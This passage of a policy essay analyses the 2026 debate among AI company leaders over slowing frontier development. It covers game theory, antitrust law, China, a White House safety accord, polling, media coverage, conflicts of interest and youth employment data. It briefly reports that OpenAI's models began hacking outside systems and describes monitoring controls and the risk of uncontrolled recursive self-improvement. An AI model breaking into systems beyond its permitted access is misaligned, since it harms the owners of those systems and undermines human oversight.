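| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 95, B gets 95 | A gets 65, B gets 105 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 105, B gets 65 | A gets 80, B gets 80 |

Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does, because it gets 105 instead of 95 if Lab B paces, and 80 instead of 65 if Lab B races. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 80, although both would prefer the 95 they would get if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is how Amodei sees the industry when he writes about a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

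The result depends on *G*, the number of points that the leader takes from the other lab. *L* is the number of points each lab loses in a disaster, and *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of disaster when neither lab, one lab or both labs race. If the other lab paces, a lab does better by racing when *G* is greater than (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*, which is 10 points here. If the other lab races, a lab does better by racing when *G* is greater than (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*L*, which is 5 points.

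If a lead is worth only 4 points, each lab does better by pacing whatever the other does, and Zuckerberg is right. If it is worth 8, each lab should do what it expects the other to do. The labs then need to trust each other, and Amodei's evaluators could solve the problem by letting each lab know what the other is doing. If a lead is worth 20, a lab gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival is pacing, so somebody has to punish the lab that races, which is Karpf's point about bank supervisors. A penalty of more than 10 points would keep both labs to an agreement, and one of more than 15 would make pacing the better choice even against a rival that raced.

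The game also shows a weakness in the idea that labs have enough incentive to be safe. *L* includes only the lab's own losses from a disaster. The harm to everybody else could be a thousand times greater without changing any number in the table. Courts can raise *L* by making companies pay for more of that harm, and tripling it would turn this prisoner's dilemma into the version in which trust is enough. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and it could not pay anyone after an extinction. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough by itself.

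Real labs compete repeatedly, releasing new models every few months, so if one breaks an agreement, its rivals can punish it by racing in the next round. That makes cooperation easier than in a game played only once. Recursive self-improvement could remove this advantage. If a lab's AI can build a better successor, which then builds a better one still, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up, and rivals would have no next round in which to punish the winner.

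It is hard to tell how much a lead is worth. Parekh relays Amodei's remark that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a lot to give up. But when Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks on 30 November, its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading. Investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei announced several other things that day.

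Amodei also thinks a careful company gains something by going first. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this reduces what a racing lab gains. He admits this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety standards he considers "woefully inadequate".

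### Antitrust law and China

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back better models for six months, their customers could argue that the companies had formed a cartel and were charging more for worse products. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

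The labs face less legal risk in sharing safety tests than in agreeing on a speed limit. They could avoid the risk entirely if Congress set the limit, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Nadella's worry about control by a few firms would remain, because a limit might protect whoever was ahead when it took effect, depending on its details. A rule that held back only the leading labs would help others catch up, so a cartel of those labs would be unlikely to want it. If the rule instead stopped every company at the same level of capability, the leaders could keep their customers while newcomers spent money to reach the level the leaders already had.

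China is the harder problem, because American law cannot bind Chinese labs. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the slowdown outlasts that lead, Chinese companies overtake the American ones and nobody has slowed the most advanced models. Amodei replies that export controls can hold China back while American labs take more care, and that America can negotiate at the same time. In a footnote to his November essay, he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline can help the two governments handle an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

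The two parts of his reply are in tension. Chip controls make it easier for American labs to slow down alone, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to think that America wants to stay ahead and has little interest in safety. The controls could still be useful in a negotiation, since America could offer to ease them in return for limits it could verify.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that Amodei relies too little on a deal with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that people need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that America's lead is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show the Chinese government that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If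 China were determined to race whatever America offered, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and Lifland differ mainly over how long the safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, export controls and a modest lead might provide most of that time, but if it takes ten years, America cannot solve the problem without China.

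### The White House lunch

The Trump administration was unsympathetic at first. Parekh writes that Washington called the appeal for a slowdown "a hoax", and Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. But on 29 September Trump gathered the technology executives at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Zuckerberg drafted the pact. An unnamed source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said that Zuckerberg began thinking about it the week before, at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner.

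Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed, along with Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving the keynote speech at an OpenAI conference that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the "four layers" of controls that companies should establish when they train and release frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including any help it could give with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into other systems.
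- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord created no legal duties, but it left open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

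The accord resembles Zuckerberg's position much more than Amodei's. Each company looks after its own models, and none of the four layers limits how fast it can improve them. The outside auditor is the closest thing to Amodei's evaluators, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord advocated "similar steps". This overstates the similarity, because an auditor can check a company's controls without the daily access that he wanted evaluators to have. The board committee's effectiveness also depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta, so a committee that displeased him would depend on his restraint.

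The only penalty for breaking the accord is embarrassment, so in the two-lab game the accord would help only if a lead were worth fairly little. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report, published during Altman's speech, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, managers at a leading lab did not act on the kind of internal warnings that the accord relies on. OpenAI did pause training after the break-in, which suggests that the incentive Zuckerberg describes exists but may take effect too late.

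Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and did not sign the accord, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished.

Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the lunch, but neither company signed, according to the reports Stan cites. Amazon's missing signature is poor evidence of Jeff Bezos's views, since he does not run the company day to day. His remark in May about premature regulation suggests that he would be wary of a legal speed limit, but he made it almost four months before Amodei proposed one. He also said "dead wrong" before Amodei's essay appeared, so it cannot be his answer to it. This evidence does not place Bezos on either side of the argument about a slowdown.

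### The order to say "super intelligence"

Trump signed an executive order on the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Compton (2026) describes "Super Intelligence" as the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. Trump asked Congress to put the new name into law and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

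The new name makes the argument about catastrophe harder to follow. Since Nick Bostrom's book in 2014, "superintelligence" has usually meant a machine that far exceeds human abilities, the kind people fear losing control of. Under the order, "super intelligence" also includes programs that sort tax forms. A law that set special conditions for superintelligence in the old sense would need another word or a very careful definition.

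The 60 days ended on 28 November. A week later, some federal agencies were still writing "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), even though Trump had called anyone who did not use the new term "the enemy". On 4 December he said the technology was super, but "sometimes it might be too super" and people had to be a little careful with it.

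Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was more worried. Giella quotes him as writing that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang's warning is difficult to reconcile with Zuckerberg's view that each lab can look after itself, unless every lab chooses to constrain self-improvement without being sure that the others will.

### What Anthropic had done by December

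Amodei published the sequel to his essay on 30 November. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the one step it could take alone. He also outlined a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, admit embedded evaluators, and submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk was unacceptable. The proposal answers much of Karpf's objection because it would give the evaluators' findings legal force.

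Two further provisions would directly limit the speed of development. One would block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The other would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next.

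Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period but exempted safety and security research. To improve its security and alignment work, it also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. Amodei calls these measures experiments and has not promised to keep them permanently.

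Lifland's group estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research.

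If the estimates are even roughly right, the waiting period would provide only a small part of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted, and the capability thresholds would have to provide most of the rest. Lifland doubts that thresholds are the right tool. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure. Applying a threshold requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is still too weak to prevent disputes about that.

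Anthropic has therefore shown that a leading lab can slow down a little on its own and even please its investors. This supports Zuckerberg's position as far as small slowdowns are concerned. But Amodei wants a law that would impose a waiting period on the whole industry at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted for itself.

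## How the dispute reaches the public, the press and lawmakers

A law like the one Dario Amodei wants is easier to pass if voters are worried about AI, and most Americans are. Jeff Bezos thinks they are worried because they keep hearing warnings about it. In May 2026 he told CNBC that students feared for their jobs "because all these smart people keep saying that", and he repeated the point in June.

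Bezos could be right about what causes the fear even if the smart people are also right about jobs, because a fear's cause is separate from whether it is justified. If he is right, concern should rise after prominent warnings, and people who read a warning should end up more worried than people who don't.

### What Americans told pollsters

Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,531 American adults in the six days to 8 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53 percent feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37 percent were not worried about this at all. Sixty-one percent of Democrats were worried, compared with 47 percent of Republicans, but age, gender and education made little difference. In August 2025, 71 percent had been concerned about AI "putting too many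 people out of work permanently" (Reuters, 2025). The earlier question was about the country and the later one about the respondent's own household, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that fear subsided.

Pollsters have to repeat the same question for years to see a trend, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that few have done so. One exception is Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly changed since. In late June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, it was 52 percent, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

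Annual polls can't show how much of the jump came from the warnings and how much came from the new AI products. The timing seems to support Bezos, because the pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in the spring of 2023. But GPT-4 came out that spring too, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time.

The years since 2023 are harder for him to explain. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs appeared in late May 2025, and Pew ran its next survey two weeks later. In that survey, 50 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, one point fewer than in 2024. After another year of warnings, the figure was two points higher, a difference that could be sampling error. But Pew's question covers AI in general, and Pew also reports that worry about job losses is rising and that young adults have become more concerned.

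Many people expected job losses before Amodei gave his number. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Of the 3,304 who had read no argument about AI beforehand, 66 percent thought it would reduce the number of jobs. Only 24 percent could identify the correct description of how a chatbot works, so most probably did not base their view on an understanding of the technology. They may well have heard it from somebody, as Bezos supposes, but not from Amodei's forecast, which came later.

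People who fear AI may also be reacting to what employers are doing. NDTV reports that American companies announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026, the most for any May since 2020, and that a study by Revelio Labs and the World Economic Forum found a 35 percent drop in entry-level job postings. The software company Intuit told its staff that month that it would lay off 17 percent of them, partly to concentrate on AI. A New Jersey freelancer told Reuters that she had lost her job writing letters to officials and suspected AI had played a part. None of this proves that AI took the jobs, but people can be afraid without proof. Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, said he went home "fairly depressed" one Friday after seeing AI agents do in hours or days what his staff with doctorates in finance took weeks or months to do.

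Using AI doesn't seem to make people much less worried about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of college graduates said they used AI regularly, compared with 34 percent of people without degrees, yet the two groups were similarly worried about their jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025, and that trust fell most among adults under 30. Gallup also notes that young adults have become more negative about AI even as they adopt it.

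When YouGov repeated some of its March 2025 questions, more people were concerned that AI would end the human race, but fewer expected it to cut jobs in their own industry. If warnings were driving both fears, the warnings about jobs were not persuading more people.

"Afraid" may also be too strong a word for many of these people. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026, respondents could choose several feelings about advances in AI, and more chose "cautious" (54 percent) than "concerned" (47 percent). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken two weeks after Bezos's interview. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps people use "likely" loosely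 when answering a pollster, or perhaps they think they can do nothing about the risk.

### What a warning does to its readers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because researchers decide at random who reads it. The largest experiment on extinction warnings is reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography.

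They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

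The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Hoes and Gilardi did not find that the headlines consistently reduced concern about immediate harms, which participants still thought AI was more likely to cause than an existential disaster. One result from May suggested some distraction, as readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after adjustment. The effect didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger.

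Bezos is therefore right that warnings can make people more worried, though the effect, a quarter of a point, is modest. It may also be a poor guide to real life, where people read warnings for months alongside replies to them. The participants were volunteers from a survey platform, balanced by gender and ideology but not a random sample of either country. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that no one measured what legislators or grant-makers pay attention to. Their attention matters because a Senate committee with limited time has to choose between extinction and biased hiring software, even though a reader can worry about both.

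Battiston and colleagues tested warnings about jobs, which are closer to what Bezos had in mind. They gave some of their 11,418 respondents a statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. In the control group, 64 percent wanted government intervention. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Optimism like Bezos's can therefore change opinion too, though it had less effect here than pessimism.

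Reading the statements did not lead respondents to activism, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent followed the link and did so. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition and 36 percent the pessimistic one.

Warning of extinction seems to be an especially poor way to recruit supporters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigners should talk about more immediate harms, such as lost work and damage to mental health. Several of them work for groups that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to test this. Andrew Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, published a letter, *How anti-AI propaganda hurts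 the public*, that expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but criticises organisations that do this sort of research, surveying the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". That is a fair complaint about campaigners who choose a message only because it works. However, these results suggest that a company that only wanted to frighten people into accepting regulation would do better to talk about jobs than extinction.

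### Personalities and labels

Most people hear these warnings from journalists rather than directly from executives. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news coverage before and after the chatbot's release and finds that the language of warning became much more common. References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more common. Andrew Ross Sorkin's first remark to Bezos about AI was similarly vague.

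Amodei received little of the media coverage of AI leaders in 2025. The media analysis company Carma examined 12,000 articles from that year. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27 percent, Jensen Huang 13 percent and Amodei 4 percent. These figures measure coverage of each leader, not warnings about AI, but they make it unlikely that Amodei alone frightened the country.

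Industry voices have had a large share of AI coverage for years. An older Reuters Institute study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly senior executives, and that 12 percent mentioned Musk. But *Disappointment or hype?* finds that three leading American dailies were mostly cautious and focused on current uses, though their tone was more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools.

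Press coverage of the dispute can focus on the quarrel between executives and neglect their arguments. After Amodei called for a slowdown, the Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) said that he "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account of the lunch at which the companies agreed on their safety accord. In that account, Huang and others challenged Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. Stan's article does not specify which warning Huang thought was false.

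That omission matters because the disagreement is largely about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It finds that they differ mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over morals. Evidence can, in principle, settle such disagreements. But *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American outlets on the left and right emphasise different AI risks and sometimes describe them in partisan language, which may encourage readers to choose a side before considering the evidence.

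The word "doomer" similarly groups different views together. Even in arguments about extinction alone, it can mean someone who thinks extinction is likely enough to be worth preventing, someone who thinks it is almost certain, or someone who has given up. Amodei belongs in the first group, but a critic who calls him a doomer can appear to have answered him by refuting fatalists. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label also turns people with similar opinions into tribes. This is plausible, but the post offers no experimental evidence for it.

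### What the leaders sell and own

Bezos told Sorkin that he routinely sells Amazon shares to pay for Blue Origin and Prometheus. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in June that investors including JPMorgan and BlackRock had backed Prometheus at a valuation of $41 billion. Amazon also has a large stake in his opponents. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 Amazon's chief executive and Altman discussed the company's new partnership with OpenAI on television (CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026)). Bezos therefore gains when Anthropic does well, even though he contradicts Amodei.

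| Leader | Sells or owns | Position that suits the interest | Position that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezos | Amazon shares, and through them part of Anthropic; Prometheus; Blue Origin | Warns against early regulation | Said in 2025 that AI was in an industrial bubble |
| Amodei | Anthropic shares; the Claude models | Wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese rivals | Proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue |
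| Altman | Runs OpenAI; told senators in 2023 that he owned no shares in it | His company opposed California's SB 1047 | Asks Washington to regulate labs like his |
| Hassabis | Runs Google DeepMind, whose parent also owns part of Anthropic | Prefers a standards body that industry pays for | Would let its reviews become binding |
| Huang | Nvidia shares; chips; Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic | Wants no new AI laws | Admits that AI will eliminate some jobs |
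| Musk | SpaceX, which includes xAI; Tesla | Signed the pause letter when his new lab had no model | Supported SB 1047, which would have covered his models |
| Zuckerberg | Meta shares with most of the votes | Wants each lab to police itself | Drafted an accord that includes outside audits |
| Gates | Microsoft shares; TerraPower, a nuclear company that could supply data centres | Would spare some uses of AI from new taxes | Wants to tax robots and AI tokens |

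Suspicion about people's motives has shaped American AI policy, even though their interests don't predict everything they say. The most visible example is a dispute between Anthropic and David Sacks, who was then the White House's AI adviser.

In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. He wrote that the child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who do the same with AI find a real creature they don't fully understand. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

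Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later, Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so Anthropic had no reason to harm them. He also said that the company preferred a single federal standard, and that SB 53, the California transparency law it had supported that autumn, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption is a good reply to Sacks's charge, which resembles the one Ng made in 2023. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would be unlikely to support a law that mostly exempts them. Sacks could answer that the law might lead to a stricter one, or that start-ups would become subject to it just as they began to threaten Anthropic. Both are possible, but he would need evidence of Anthropic's intentions, such as internal documents or a bill it drafted to burden small companies.

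By September 2026 Sacks had a different explanation of the companies' motives. He wrote that slowing down was good business for Anthropic and OpenAI because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and because customers wanted reliable models anyway. He also accused them of seeking a cartel. His liability argument relies on much of what Amodei was warning about, because a company has little liability to fear if its models could never help carry out such an attack.

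A speaker's motive affects how strong a warning is as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some AI danger is real, and that an independent scientist would have a 90 percent chance of warning about it if it is real and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The scientist's warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25 percent chance. An executive who profits from alarm might have a 90 percent chance of warning if the danger is real and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. The executive's warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11 percent.

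The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a speaker's interest can make a warning nearly useless as evidence without making the danger any less likely. The estimate would fall only if the executive were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real than when it was. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance from people who gain when customers and governments are relaxed about AI, including Bezos and Huang. It doesn't apply to evidence that others can check, such as a model's behaviour in a published test, which doesn't depend on who owns shares in the company.

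### Courts, campaigns and governments

The clearest documented legal effect of the leaders' warnings is a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other non-profits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The non-profits want to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

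The warnings could help show that the companies knew of a danger, but they don't establish that the danger is real or that the companies broke the law. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition statute also have to show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm lies in the future. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives to keep quiet. If executives keep warning anyway, it will be harder to argue that they do it because it benefits their companies.

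The bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress is better evidence about regulatory capture than anything Sacks cited. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

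Anthropic drafted weaker rules than Congress was already considering, which would be strange if it were using fear to get burdensome ones. The draft fits a different suspicion, that the company wanted a law it could accept and fewer state laws to deal with. Six weeks later, Amodei outlined a tougher law. Critics may have pushed him towards it, but the timing doesn't prove it.

Companies and executives on both sides of the dispute have also funded election campaigns. Leading the Future opposes state-by-state AI rules. It is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates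 who favour AI safeguards.

These donations are on record, but their effect on legislation is mostly assumed. Leading the Future early on targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Yet advertisements from its network attacked him over his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration authorities, not over AI. That makes sense if only 6 percent of voters consider AI a leading issue, but it also means the vote is not evidence of whether they agreed with him about AI.

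On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

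Amodei had given the same reason for a slowdown in September, and his second essay appeared on the day of Burnham's speech. But Burnham could have got the idea elsewhere, because Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had been warning British governments about loss of control since at least 2023. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come first, so the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September will have to wait.

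## What employment and productivity figures show

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, slightly lower than in May 2025, when Dario Amodei warned that it could reach 10 to 20 percent. There is little sign of Jeff Bezos's labour shortage either, since hiring has stalled and employees are getting a smaller share of national income. The clearest change is among people in their early twenties, who are getting fewer of the jobs in which AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of that change AI has caused.

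### Forecasts that could turn out false

Amodei's warning about unemployment is the easiest to check. For it to come true by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise from 6.8 million to 17 million, or by about 240,000 a month. Unemployment rose that fast around the 2008 financial crisis, going from 5 to 10 percent in less than two years. The low rate in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2030, but it does rule out the early end of Amodei's range, which began at one year.

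His other claim, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, has to be checked indirectly. The best available substitute measure is the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the occupations most exposed to AI. It leaves out people who start an office career later, at 30 for example, but it covers most of the workers he was worried about.

Bezos's argument doesn't include a number or a date, but it implies that certain employment and productivity figures should rise and others should fall. Most of them would move the opposite way if Amodei were right.

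| Measure | Would support Amodei | Would support Bezos |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10 percent or more by May 2030 | Stays low |
| Jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | Fall by half between May 2025 and May 2030 | Recover |
| Vacancies per unemployed person | Well below one | Well above one for several years |
| Pay after inflation | Stagnates or falls | Rises quickly |
| Couples with two full-time earners | Fewer, because one cannot find work | Fewer, although work is easy to find |
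| Food and housing prices | No clear forecast | Fall relative to pay |

No single row is enough to show whether Bezos is right. In early 2022, American employers had about two vacancies for every unemployed person because businesses were reopening after the pandemic, not because of AI. A labor shortage of the kind Bezos expects would have to last longer and come with rapidly rising productivity.

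### Young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups, using ratings of how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most susceptible groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three.

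The study's headline figure of 19 percent combines these two changes. If both sets of occupations had employed 100 young people at the start, the exposed ones would now employ 89 and the others 110, a gap of 19 percent. Employment of young people in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations, but it has fallen by only 11 percent from its starting level.

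By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. If it kept widening at that pace, it would reach about 36 percent in May 2030. That would be very bad for a generation of graduates, but it would be less than the half that Amodei predicted, even though this measure includes losses from before his forecast.

Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, much as Axios's reporters had predicted when they published Amodei's forecast. Young people already in those jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

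The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic, Amodei's company, which publishes data on whether people use its Claude models to do a task for them or to help them do it themselves. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly use Claude for help, and among workers over 40, using Claude for help was associated with slightly faster job growth. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

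Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, which fits neither a glut of applicants nor a shortage of staff in the exposed ones. But base salary excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and many employers would rather leave a post empty than offer a lower salary.

It is uncertain how far these results apply outside ADP's customers. The sample contains few very small firms and overrepresents people in exposed occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2022 to 2024, they found a gap of 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that included zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen trace the discrepancy mainly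 to education, health care and public administration. They also call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

Evidence from France shows a similar trend. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France on 8 October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

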